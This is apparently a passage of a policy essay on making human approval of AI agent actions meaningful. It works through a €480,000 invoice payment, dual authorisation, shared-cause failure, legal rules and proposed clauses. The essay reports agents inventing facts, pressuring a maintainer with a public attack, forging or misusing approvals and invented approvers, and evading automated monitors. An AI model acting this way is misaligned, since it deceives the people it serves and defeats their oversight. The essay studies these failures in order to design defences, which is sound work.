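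Unplanned deception can therefore meet the conditions, and probably does when an agent makes up facts to get a decision. It would be strange, though, to call an ordinary error a deceptive technique, for example if the agent had misread an email and mistakenly reported a call that a colleague never made. The preamble also makes an exception of sorts for distortion caused by factors that the provider or deployer could not control or reasonably foresee. That defence weakens with each published incident, because similar behaviour becomes easier to foresee.

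The remaining conditions may matter more in practice. The company would have to show that the clerk approved because of the false statement and not out of habit, which it could not do if the clerk never read explanations. The loss of €480,000 is surely significant, but the victim is a company, and the article refers to harm to a "person". The Act's preamble mentions financial interests, which suggests that economic harm counts, though not necessarily harm to a company.

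The ban would probably not cover the pressure on the open-source maintainer, even if it had happened in the EU, because the maintainer did not make the decision the agent wanted. It is also hard to apply Article 5 to habituation. Sending too many requests is bad design, but it is a manipulative technique only if a person or the agent uses the volume to get approval for requests that would otherwise be refused.

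### Remedies for inattention and pressure

**Fewer and larger decisions.** If the clerk sees sixty requests a day, the simplest remedy is to stop asking about the fifty that hardly matter. A mandate can cover small payments to known suppliers. Anthropic's figures on plans and prompts are consistent with the idea that people engage more with larger decisions, but they come from ordinary use, not from a test of a remedy. Removing trivial requests is safer than merging important ones, because a fraudulent account number is easier to miss inside a plan to pay forty invoices.

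**Limits on requests.** Limiting requests protects against an attacker who deliberately repeats them. In September 2022 someone with a stolen password repeatedly sent login requests to an Uber contractor's phone until the contractor accepted one. An agent could similarly keep rewording a refused request and sending it again. Claude Code's automated check limits this. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to decide instead. Companies could also limit requests to human approvers, so that after a third refusal the agent can't ask again until someone other than the agent reopens the request.

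There is little direct evidence on how much a daily limit would improve attention. The coding study suggests the benefit would be bounded, because if testers catch 17% early in a session, a limit that kept every session short would still leave 83% undetected.

**Neutral wording.** The agent should not write the text that the approver uses to decide. Trusted request cards keep it from doing so, and in Kodathala and colleagues' tests, removing the agent's explanation protected a simulated approver who would otherwise have believed it. Anthropic similarly hides the agent's own messages from its automated check so that the agent cannot talk the check into a bad decision. Including those messages along with tool results made the check worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. None of these approvers was human, but Hackenburg and colleagues' results with real people suggest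 the same policy. If a company wants to keep the agent's explanation, it could at least limit it to two or three sentences.

**Planted test cases.** People often miss things they rarely encounter. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for target objects in cluttered pictures resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people stay alert when targets became rare again.

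Airports use this by inserting images of fictional weapons into the X-ray scans their staff examine. A finance department could insert a false invoice every week or so, with payment blocked in advance, and tell the clerk immediately whether they had caught it. AESIA's objection to planting errors in live use is weaker if the planted item cannot take effect, as in the coding study, which changed only the text of a prompt. But the evidence comes from visual search, and a clerk may learn to recognise the test invoices without getting better at spotting real fraud.

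**Time to decide.** Extra time works best when the approver has a task to do during it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several designs with 199 people who received advice from a simulated AI. Some people had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. As a group, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when the advice and an explanation appeared immediately. People most disliked the designs that were most effective, which helps explain why software companies rarely use them.

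A bank could adapt this by asking the clerk to type the last four digits of the supplier's account number from the company's own records before the card shows the one on the order. A countdown before the "approve" button becomes active would be easier to build, but the clerk could spend it reading something else.

**A right to refuse without penalty.** An approver who expects trouble for saying no will find reasons to say yes. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s suggest that people are much more likely to refuse when refusal seems possible. In a standard version, 26 of 40 people kept giving what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. When two other supposed participants refused first, only four of 40 continued to the end. These experiments support the remedy only indirectly, because office work is much less dramatic and they did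 not test a formal right to refuse. The settlement over robo-signing took a step in the same direction by barring the bank from paying signers by volume in a way that encouraged haste.

An AI agent may also penalize a person for refusing. Lynch and colleagues describe a real case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, rejected a change proposed by an agent running on OpenClaw. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to make him reverse the decision. A company that wants its clerk to feel free to refuse therefore has to restrain both its managers and the agent. The agent should not be able to respond to a refusal by complaining to the finance manager that the clerk is holding up an urgent payment.

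## Dual authorisation and the independence of the second approver

Dual authorisation exists so that a finance manager can still refuse a fake invoice after an AI agent has persuaded a clerk to approve it. It gives less protection if whatever misled the clerk also reaches the manager.

### Five rules that people call "four eyes"

In banking law, the phrase often refers to a bank's senior management. EU law lets a supervisor license a bank only if at least two people effectively direct its business. This rule prevents one person from running a bank alone, but it doesn't require two people to approve each loan or payment.

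A second meaning comes from lending. Under a long-standing rule in BaFin's *Mindestanforderungen an das Risikomanagement* (MaRisk, 2026), the German financial supervisor's rules on risk management, a loan that carries significant risk needs two votes in favour. One comes from the front office, which brings in the business, and the other from the back office, which does not, so the two voters are different people with different incentives.

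The current version of the rule, dated 30 June 2026, no longer covers the large banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly, although some may keep applying parts of it voluntarily, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin's 9th revision of the MaRisk* (2026). Small banks could previously merge the two offices only if they had no more than €100 million in loans, just two senior managers and a simple structure. The revision makes such exemptions easier to use, according to an article on the legal platform Mondaq.

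In financial reporting, dual authorisation usually means segregation of duties. Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of listed companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also report on those controls. Section 404 does not require two approvals. Companies typically divide the work so that one employee adds a supplier to the records, another approves the invoice and a third releases the money. These employees do not necessarily check each other's work.

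Dual authorisation in the strict sense appears in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards for US government systems. Its control AC-3(2) requires two authorised individuals to approve a command before the system executes it, and each organisation chooses which commands this covers. A separate control, AC-5, covers segregation of duties, which includes keeping staff who manage access rights away from audit functions, as STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties* shows. The control for system changes, reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, is stricter than AC-3(2) because both people must have the skill to judge whether the change is correct.

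Software teams use "dual authorisation" for code review, where someone other than the author has to approve a change, so two people take part but only one approves.

| Arrangement | What the people do | How one AI agent could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Two directors of a bank | Run the business together | Prepare the papers that both rely on |
| Front-office and back-office votes | Judge the same loan from different departments | Write the credit analysis that both departments read |
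| Segregation of duties | Carry out different steps of one process | Work in the accounts of several employees |
| Dual authorisation | Approve the same command | Trigger both approvals |
| Code review | One writes, the other approves | Write through one account and approve through another |

The company's rule for payments above €100,000 is dual authorisation in the strict sense, because the clerk and the manager both approve the same order.

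### Two people for a biometric match

The EU AI Act's two-person rule covers only remote biometric identification. For example, if a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, under Article 14(5) as the European Commission reproduces it. Each person must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

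The word "verified" suggests that each person examines the evidence, for example by comparing the camera image with the photograph on the list. "Separately" suggests that neither simply adopts the other's conclusion. On this reading, a supervisor who signs off the operator's finding without looking at the images has confirmed the match but not verified it. The article does not specify whether the second person may know the first person's answer, or whether both may rely on the same summary.

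The Act's preamble is less strict. The passage in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* allows the two people to belong to the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. Automatic logging of both verifications by the system can be enough. If an agent can click in both accounts, the log will contain two verifications and appear to be in order. A recital guides interpretation but cannot override the article, so an authority could still find that two people had not carried out the verifications, but it would need evidence from outside the log.

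Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt from the rule only where EU or national law treats a second verification as disproportionate. Such a law could remove the check in cases where a false match does the most damage, such as when it leads to an arrest.

### What two approvals assume

All these rules assume that defeating them takes two people, who either collude or both make a mistake about the same action. *CC Separation of Duties*, the Missouri Office of Administration's guideline for state agencies, states that malicious collusion is much less likely than one person misbehaving alone.

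An agent can make the assumption of independence false without any collusion or dishonesty by the approvers. If the clerk and the manager both let the same assistant work in their browsers, it can give both approvals without either of them acting. An IT department that runs one agent with administrator rights creates the same problem.

The agent may instead be unable to approve but write the summary that both approvers read. A single false statement in that summary, such as "Invoice matches the purchase order, account number checked", can mislead both of them even if they read carefully. Both approvals are then genuine but depend on the same false statement.

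A less obvious case arises when the agent can approve only as the clerk. The manager sees the forged approval and assumes somebody has already checked the invoice, so the forgery also weakens the one real review. An agent might even invent the second approver, much as Mythos 5 invented supporters for its malicious code. A system that counts accounts would not detect this unless somebody had tied each account to a real employee.

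### The common-cause calculation

Reliability engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. Two pumps are little better than one if a single flood can disable both. The beta-factor model is a simple way to estimate how much a shared cause contributes to failures.

Suppose each approver misses a share p of bad payments, and a fraction β of those misses has a cause that affects both approvers. Those misses, βp, get past both people. The remaining misses, (1−β)p, are independent and coincide only by chance. The probability that both approvers miss a bad payment is therefore:

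P(both miss) = βp + ((1−β)p)²

With three approvers and a cause that affects all of them, the square becomes a cube. If each person misses one bad payment in ten (p = 0.1), the results are as follows:

| β | Two approvers miss | Three approvers miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent) | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| 1 (always the same cause) | 0.100 | 0.100 |

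At β = 0.2, about three-quarters of the payments that both approvers miss get through because of the shared cause. A third approver would cut the misses tenfold if all three were independent, but at this β helps very little, so a company that responds to a fraud by adding another signature may gain almost no protection. More careful approvers help more. If each person's miss rate fell to 0.05 while β stayed at 0.2, the joint rate would fall to about 0.012, nearly as low as full independence would achieve at the original miss rate.

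These values of β are illustrative. A company could estimate its own by sending the same false invoices to both approvers and counting how often they miss the same ones. But an average from such tests would probably understate the danger from an agent or an attacker, because the agent's summary may be accurate for a thousand invoices and false for the one that matters. If neither approver checks beyond the summary, β for that invoice is close to 1.

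BaFin requires banks to consider concentrations of risk in their loans, including those that arise when common factors link risks that look separate. The same reasoning applies to the people who approve the loans, because common factors can also link approvers who look independent.

A miss rate of one in ten is also generous. In Anthropic's coding study, testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Two independent reviewers of that quality would both miss 0.864² of them, or about 75%, and so catch about 25%. It would take sixteen such reviewers to catch 90%. (The formula with β above zero is an approximation for fairly rare misses, so it does not suit rates this high. If the two reviewers always failed together, the catch rate would simply stay at 13.6%.)

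When an agent forges both approvals, nobody receives the request, so nobody can catch a problem with it. Neither p nor β applies, because both describe people who have received the request. It therefore makes sense for a company to secure both approvals against forgery before it spends money on making the approvers more independent.

### False confirmations at Société Générale

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale announced a loss of €4.9 billion on unauthorised bets by one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel. The bank already separated functions as regulators expect, with traders making the trades and other departments recording, confirming and checking them.

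Kerviel hid his bets behind fictitious trades that appeared to offset them. Control staff noticed anomalies and questioned him several times, but they accepted his explanations, some of which he supported with forged emails that seemed to confirm the trades. He had worked in a department that processed trades, so he knew what the staff would look for.

The criminal courts did not accept Kerviel's claim that his superiors knew about the bets. By their account, he got past several separate controls without a colleague's help. The controls were independent on the organisation chart, but much of the evidence they relied on came from Kerviel himself. In 2016 an appeals court reduced the damages he owed the bank from €4.9 billion to €1 million because failures in the bank's controls had contributed to the loss.

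A manager who asks the agent whether the supplier's new account number is genuine is in a similar position to those control staff. The agent can answer at once and attach an email it has forged in the supplier's name.

### A wire that the back office stopped

The Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced charges against three men on 5 November over an alleged $129 million impersonation fraud, whose targets included a New York investment bank. The allegations are unproven, and the men are presumed innocent.

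The alleged method gave employees a false second opinion. According to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), the supposed chief executive would refer an employee to a lawyer at a well-known firm, who was also an impostor and eventually told the employee where to send the money. Brinsa points out that a lawyer who already knows about a deal can seem to vouch for it independently. One group controlled both of these apparently separate sources. Prosecutors also describe a handwritten script meant to persuade employees not to discuss the matter with colleagues, which would have cut them off from a real second opinion.

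In New York, the employee authorised a wire, reportedly for about $2.85 million, and the back office stopped it. The indictment does not give the reason. The staff may have checked the account, or the payment may have exceeded a routine limit. Brinsa adds that the same approach allegedly cost a Rhode Island bank about $2.68 million the following month. CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* reports that the group targeted thousands of companies, so one stopped wire is little evidence of how often a back office succeeds.

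Still, the case points to a safeguard that two signatures alone do not provide, because somebody who had not been on the calls could hold the money after an authorised person had approved. The control staff at Société Générale could also ask questions, but they put them to the trader.

### Who counts as a reviewer

The company has to decide whose approvals count before it redesigns the approval process for the €480,000 payment. The clerk told the agent to process invoices, so the clerk is arguably more the payment's author than its reviewer.

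GitHub treats its own coding agent, Copilot, this way. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that if a project requires approvals, "your approval of a Copilot pull request won't count" (a pull request is a proposed change), so another reviewer must approve it. An earlier version of the guidance specifies that this applies to whoever asked Copilot for the change. Without such a rule, one person could have an agent write the code and then approve it, leaving only one human in a process designed for two. The AI Act's preamble is more lenient, since it lets the operator of a biometric system be one of the two verifiers.

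The rule works only when the service records that an agent did the work and who asked for it. At Bashi, agents submitted approvals through the technical lead's account, so GitHub treated them as the lead's own. The company therefore has to give the agent its own login at the bank, with permission to prepare payments but not to approve them.

### A better dual approval for the €480,000

With those changes, the bank's portal could handle the payment like this:

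1. The agent enters the order under its own login, and the portal records the clerk as the requester. The clerk can withdraw the payment but cannot approve it. The two approvals must come from the finance manager and the financial controller.
2. The manager and the controller each use their own phone with a trusted display. Each enrols it in person at the bank. Neither can enrol or reset the other's phone, and nobody can replace a lost one by email.
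3. The manager compares the invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record, then checks the account number against old bank statements. The controller checks the account number against the supplier file, which no agent may edit. Neither reads the agent's summary, and neither sees the other's decision before recording their own.
4. The company has never paid this account, so an employee who has not dealt with the invoice telephones the supplier. They take the number from an old contract and ask the supplier to read out its account details.
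5. The bank holds the payment until the next working day and notifies both approvers and the treasurer on their phones. Any of the three can stop it.

Recovery, the process of replacing a lost phone, is the step most likely to fail. If the same help desk can replace both approvers' phones after a convincing email, two well-protected phones are no safer than one. The company could give the two approvers different recovery routes, or have the bank require anyone who loses a phone to visit in person.

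In the third step, it is better for both the manager and the controller to check the account number, the most dangerous detail, each from a different source. Making the manager responsible only for the goods and the controller only for the account would reduce the causes of error they share, but only one person would then look at the account number. Under the formula, a false account would get past the company with probability p instead of something near p².

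The call-back follows Brinsa's suggestion to call the executive at a number the company already has. Somebody who was not on the original call should then confirm the receiving account with information that the callers did not supply. An agent or fraudster who can imitate a voice on an incoming call will find it much harder to answer a call to the supplier's real switchboard. The check fails if somebody has already changed the number in the supplier file, so the old contract is a better source. For a new supplier, which has no old contract, the company might take the number from a public business register and hold the payment for longer.

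A delay helps only if people learn about the payment in time, through a channel the agent cannot read, and know that they may stop it. NIST warns organisations to consider the risk of dual authorisation where public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. Supplier payments rarely belong in that category. If the company wants an emergency route, it needs two people of its own and has to be inaccessible to the agent, since Bashi's agents were able to suspend the approval rule under a recorded emergency procedure.

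NIST also recommends that organisations consider rotating approvers to make collusion harder. Rotation is less effective against an agent, because each new approver may have the same assistant in their browser. It would help mainly against an agent that had learned which arguments work on a particular approver.

All this might take three employees half an hour. That is reasonable for a €480,000 payment but excessive for a €900 invoice, so the company would need a mandate or a lighter check for small payments. A firm with no controller could ask its outside accountant to be the second approver, which may improve independence if the accountant uses different systems.

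### An AI system as the second reviewer

Software companies can now let an AI system act as the second approver. GitHub announced on 1 September, in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), that administrators can let Copilot submit approvals that count towards the number a project requires. The feature is in preview and off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. In *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it better built than the headline suggests, but advises developers to talk to somebody outside their team before switching it on.

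A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to changes written by bots, including Copilot's own agent. A company that turns on both features should require an approval besides Copilot's on any change that Copilot wrote. Otherwise the only human involved might be the person who asked for the change, whose own approval GitHub does not count.

Anthropic's tool for the same purpose distinguishes more clearly between human and AI approval. *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file that sets how many people must approve a change and where Claude may approve. Billing code might need two people, for example, though the author can count as one of them. The guide also lists several ways a change can go through when no person except its author has looked at it. GitHub may accept Claude's approval as the one approval its own rule requires, and under some settings Claude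 can approve a change without any review. Once the other prerequisites are in place, anyone who can add a policy file to the main code can turn the tool on, so the file needs at least as much protection as the code it governs.

Where a law or standard requires two people to approve an action, an AI approval cannot replace either person's. Article 14(5) refers to natural persons, and NIST's controls refer to individuals. Section 404 and most internal rules are more flexible because the company largely designs its own controls. The company should still describe those controls accurately, since an auditor who reads "two approvals" will probably assume that two people approved.

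An AI reviewer may nevertheless catch more than a second person would. In Anthropic's coding study, the automated check and the human tester together missed about 10% of the dangerous commands, whereas two independent testers would have missed 75%. However, the tester and the check did not fail independently. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check caught, but only 5% (six of 116) of those it missed. The count is small, but it suggests that some commands were hard for both to catch.

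The study combined two separate verdicts on each command, so it does not show what would happen if the tester knew that a machine had already passed the command. The manager may well check a payment less carefully if it is marked as already passed by a machine.

An AI reviewer can also share weaknesses with the agent it reviews. If both run on the same model, they may overlook the same detail, and an instruction that an attacker hides in the invoice may mislead both. A reviewer from a different developer that checks the payment order and the supplier file without seeing the agent's explanation would be less likely to fail for the same reasons as the agent.

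For the €480,000 payment, the company could have such a reviewer examine the order before the manager and the controller receive it. The reviewer could stop the payment, but its consent would not count as an approval, and the approvers would not learn that it had found nothing wrong. A mistaken objection would delay payment to the supplier. If an attacker took over the reviewer, two people would still have to approve the payment.

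## What the law could require instead of a bare sign-off

Separately enrolled phones, a call-back and a one-day hold would make the €480,000 payment much safer, but few laws require anything like them. Under most rules that require human approval, whatever the company's system records as an approval is enough. A legislature could require better proof, but it should first decide whether the approval requirement is worth keeping.

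### The case for mandatory approval

The usual argument for requiring human approval assumes that people catch errors machines miss, that an approval makes somebody responsible, that others can later prove it took place, and that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

People catch some errors that machines miss, but not reliably. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies expect of them. The testers who stopped about one dangerous command in seven fit that conclusion. A defender of sign-offs can reply that an approver only needs to know something the machine doesn't, not to outperform it on average. For example, the finance manager may have heard that the supplier closed its factory in spring. This is a good reply, but it supports a duty to check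 the payment against something other than the agent's own description of it, and a click alone doesn't involve that check.

Approval also gives an auditor or a victim somebody to question, but that person may be blamed unfairly. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame, even with little control over the system. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

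After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture. A defender of mandatory approval can answer that the law may separate the duty to explain a decision from liability for it. The GDPR already does something like this by making the company liable for its reviewer's failures.

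Ordinary approval records do not prove that a clerk approved a payment. Trusted devices solve only part of this problem, because they cannot show that the clerk thought about the payment. Two identity specialists at NIST warn that "consent fatigue" undermines the accountability that human approval should provide.

Still, the law often accepts partial proof. In England, two witnesses must watch a person sign a will, but they don't have to know what it contains, and relatives can still contest it for undue influence. Witnessing makes disputes over forgery rarer without preventing other disputes, and a signed approval could do the same.

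Whether the benefit exceeds the cost depends on the action. Suppose a share f of requests is bad, each bad one would cost L, and the approver stops a share k of those that nothing else would have stopped. If an approval costs c, it pays for itself when:

f × k × L > c

If a careful check costs €90 in staff time and stops half of the bad payments, it is worth doing for a €480,000 payment when more than about one such payment in 2,700 is bad. For a €900 invoice, more than one in five would have to be bad.

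The formula leaves out how requests affect each other. Each extra approval takes attention from the others and so lowers k for all of them. Anthropic also reports figures from ordinary use of its coding agent in May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This comparison is weakened because users chose their own setting, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, and because a language model graded the harm. Still, the figures don't support a rule that people should approve everything.

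### Demanding proof that a person approved

Breckenridge and colleagues would keep human approval and make it enforceable. They think the strong guarantee can help enforce policies that mandate human oversight, since people may hand their approvals to an agent out of laziness or so they can blame it later.

An inspector could verify a sample of signatures without trusting the company's logs, which is an advantage over almost everything regulators can examine today. But a company could pass that inspection even if its approvers never read what they signed. A law that required only valid signatures might make careless approval more common, because companies would get credit for buying signing devices but not for giving approvers time to review.

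### Testing oversight before relying on it

Green thinks the usual policies fail to help and also do harm, because an agency can make a flawed algorithm acceptable enough to adopt by promising that a person will catch its mistakes. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review that justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

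Green is writing about governments. Democratic review makes little sense for a company's supplier payments, but the demand for evidence would apply well to them. Under such a rule, the company could not count the finance manager as a safeguard until tests showed that the manager stops bad payments.

The tests would take a small firm a long time. To be 95% confident that an approver catches at least 90% of false invoices, the firm would need to plant 29 and have the approver catch them all. At one a week, that takes more than half a year, and a single miss raises the number to 46. A bank or software supplier could test the same approval screen on many customers' staff and share the results. A small firm would then know whether the screen works for people in general, but not whether its own manager is careful.

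### Making the institution responsible

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. He borrows from the design of democracies, which do not rely on officials being good. His principles include giving reasons, limiting how long people hold a role, and making decisions collectively.

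Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that lawmakers often insert a person into a system without deciding what the person is for. The person may be there to correct errors, justify a decision, treat the affected person with dignity, slow the process down, or merely take the blame. These jobs need different conditions. The clerk, who is there to correct errors, needs reliable records and time. A rejected job applicant may be owed a person who will listen, even if the machine ranks applicants more accurately. If the purpose is only delay, the bank can hold the payment until the next day without requiring anyone's approval.

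On this view, the company's managers would answer for the whole arrangement, including how many requests each approver receives and what happens to people who refuse. That responds directly to Elish's worry. But duties on institutions easily turn into paperwork. Companies already offer an organisation chart as proof that a reviewer has authority, for example. An inspector would have to look at what people did, perhaps by asking to see the last ten refusals and what followed each one.

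### Automated review, with people for high stakes

Anthropic objects that approval prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Its alternative is an automated check of each action, aimed at irreversible, destructive or outward-facing steps. In October it announced that the check would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several plans, not only in the coding tool. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

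In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The check caught the mismatch. But when Apollo Research, a British safety company, attacked the check with synthetic cases, it missed 12% of them, and it still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also sells the agents whose work the check speeds up, and its evidence comes almost entirely from software, not from payments.

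Adopting this position would also mean changing any statute that requires a person's approval, because automated review doesn't provide it. A legislature would have to narrow the requirement and define "high-stakes", a term Anthropic leaves its users to define.

### What each position would cost and secure

The costs below are rough estimates for a firm with two approvers.

| Position | What a regulator would inspect | Cost to a small firm | Which of the four facts it secures |
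|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of approval | Enrolment records, device certificates and a sample of signatures | Up to a few hundred euros for two devices, plus delays when one is lost | Act and content, and identity if enrolment was sound |
| Tested oversight | How the firm ran its tests, the catch rates, and what it did after a failure | Months of planted cases, or a fee for a supplier's tested system | Judgement, as a habit and not in a particular case |
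| Institutional duty | Each approver's purpose, workload, pay and record of refusals | Several days of management time a year | Good conditions for judgement, but none of the other three |
| Automated review | The check's miss rate, its protection from the agent, and the rules for involving a person | Little or nothing for coding, where Anthropic has dropped the extra charge on several plans; probably a subscription for payments | None for routine actions; more attention for judgement in the rest |

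Only requiring proof would stop the agent from approving in the clerk's name, but it wouldn't help a tired clerk. The positions therefore conflict less than they seem to, and a law could use each where it works best.

### Objections to requiring attested devices

**Privacy.** Attestation can reveal what device a person owns. Makers of FIDO security keys reduce this risk by giving the same attestation key to at least 100,000 devices. A single key used everywhere would also let companies link a person's approvals, but using a separate key for each service mostly prevents this. For records that must pass between companies, Luitel proposes a short-lived task number that contains no name or account number and is visible only to the companies involved.

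Employees have another reason to object to a signed log of every approval, because it is also a minute-by-minute record of their work. If the employer uses the log to rank them by speed, approvals will get faster and worse. But banning all analysis of approval times would go too far, because the time people take is one of the few signs that they are reading. The law could allow the employer to use the log for audits and disputes but not to set pay.

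Requiring approval on a trusted device could exclude some people. Some have no recent phone, and some have fingerprints that sensors cannot read. Blind approvers are the hardest case, because a screen reader has to read the request and operate the buttons, which a trusted device must stop an agent from doing. An approval app could read the request aloud itself, without giving other software access, and a bank could accept approvals in person at a branch. Both cost money, so banks will be slow to offer them unless the law requires it.

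**Dependence on a few manufacturers.** A law that required certificates like those Countersign uses would give Google, Apple and Ledger some control over who can approve a payment in Europe. A phone may fail Google's check if its owner has replaced the standard software with a more secure version. Legislators can reduce the problem by specifying what a device must do rather than who must certify it. Bank-issued tokens would then qualify, but each bank would have to decide which manufacturers' certificates to trust, and most would probably accept the same three.

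Strong proof of approval counts against an approver even if they were deceived or overworked. This worsens the problem of blame that Elish describes, unless the law also specifies what that evidence does not prove.

### Bills and guidance in late 2026

The US bill closest to the subject is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, which is mainly a competition measure. Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee with no cosponsor listed (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). No further action appears to have followed. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

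The bill would let people appoint an agent to act for them on large online platforms "on the same terms as a user", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. Agent providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. Their agents would have to follow the user's instructions and keep records in real time, and no contract could waive these duties.

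Under the bill, agents would reach a platform through a separate entrance, so the platform would know it was dealing with an agent. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address an agent that controls a user's browser and appears to the platform as the user, which is how the clerk's agent works. The bill also doesn't settle when an agent can bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent with valid credentials does something unauthorised.

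The June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) covered only consumer-facing services with more than 50 million US customers. If the bill kept that limit, it would probably not reach a bank's portal for businesses. The draft barred an agent from passing its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission, which would have helped with instructions that weaken as agents hand them on. It also let users tell an agent to delete its records, so an approver who had quietly delegated an approval could delete the best evidence of the delegation.

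NIST's work is at an early stage. In a February concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to tie an agent's identity to a person's for human approvals, and how to trace an agent's actions back to a person's authorisation in a way the person cannot later deny. These are the right questions for the company's payment, which the proposed project would cover because it deals with agents inside organisations. The project leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, which are the harder problem for a shop or a bank.

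The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a November talk by Galluzzo (2026). In one response, two industry coalitions asked for records that clearly separate what a person intended from what the agent did, Kotz reports. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has published a summary of the comments and accepts new ones at any time, but its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still describes the project as a potential one. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's term for AI.) If the project goes ahead, it will produce a voluntary, practical guide for companies, with worked examples.

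Cybersecurity agencies have been more definite about when to ask a person. Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends keeping human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. The US agency CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May. Anthropic's position is similar, but unlike Anthropic, these agencies don't sell AI agents.

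Singapore has the most developed scheme for finance. On 3 July the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), its central bank and financial regulator, published a paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), with banks and technology companies. SAFR starts from the problem that agents increasingly act too fast for a person to step in, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. It therefore sorts each action as it happens into one of four outcomes: the action goes ahead, goes ahead with a flag for later review, waits for a person, or fails (PYMNTS, *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*).

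Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* adds that SAFR defines what the institution records at each decision, and that companies have applied it to payments and treasury work. The white paper is not binding. MAS said in August that its general AI risk guidelines, which it was still finalising, would cover agents through broad principles rather than technical rules. A separate national framework from January 2026 calls for organisations to define the significant checkpoints at which a person must give approval, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026).

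Regulators are coming to agree that people should approve only what matters most, but they have done much less to settle what should count as proof that a person approved it.

### A sample clause

A law could grade the proof by the stakes, and draw on all four positions:

1. This clause applies when a law, or a control agreed between an organisation and a relying service, requires a person to approve an action.
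2. The relying service must obtain the evidence listed below before it acts. It must treat all payments that an organisation requests in one day as a single payment if they go to the same payee.
3. The organisation must give each approver enough time, a source of information that the requesting agent cannot alter, and authority to refuse without penalty.
4. Evidence that a person approved an action does not by itself show that the person was at fault. An organisation that breaches paragraph 3 may not recover its loss from the approver.
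5. The relying service must offer a method of approval that needs neither a personal phone nor biometric data, at no cost to the approver.
6. A relying service that acts without the required evidence bears the loss, unless the organisation set out to deceive it.

| Stakes | Required evidence |
|---|---|
| **Low:** up to €10,000 and easy to reverse | A mandate that covers the action, an automated check, and a record stating that no person approved the action individually |
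| **Medium:** up to €100,000, or hard to reverse | An approval tied to the exact action, given on a device that the agent cannot operate or imitate |
| **High:** above €100,000, or a risk of serious harm to a person | The same from every approver the rule requires, with the strong guarantee; a note of what each approver checked and against which source; and results from tests of the approval process with false requests |

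The €480,000 payment is in the high category. If the agent clicks "approve" in the clerk's browser, the bank has no signature from the clerk's device and must refuse the payment. If it pays anyway, it bears the loss. This rule would reverse the likely result in New York, where the company now bears the loss even when the clerk was merely careless. In the EU, the rule would matter most to companies that have waived their protection and to clerks whom a court might find grossly negligent.

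The bank chooses which approvals to accept and can protect itself by refusing the payment, whereas the company cannot make the bank's portal any safer. This answers the objection banks would raise, that they are paying for their customers' mistakes. Banks would still pass on some of the cost, and a small bank might stop offering large online payments.

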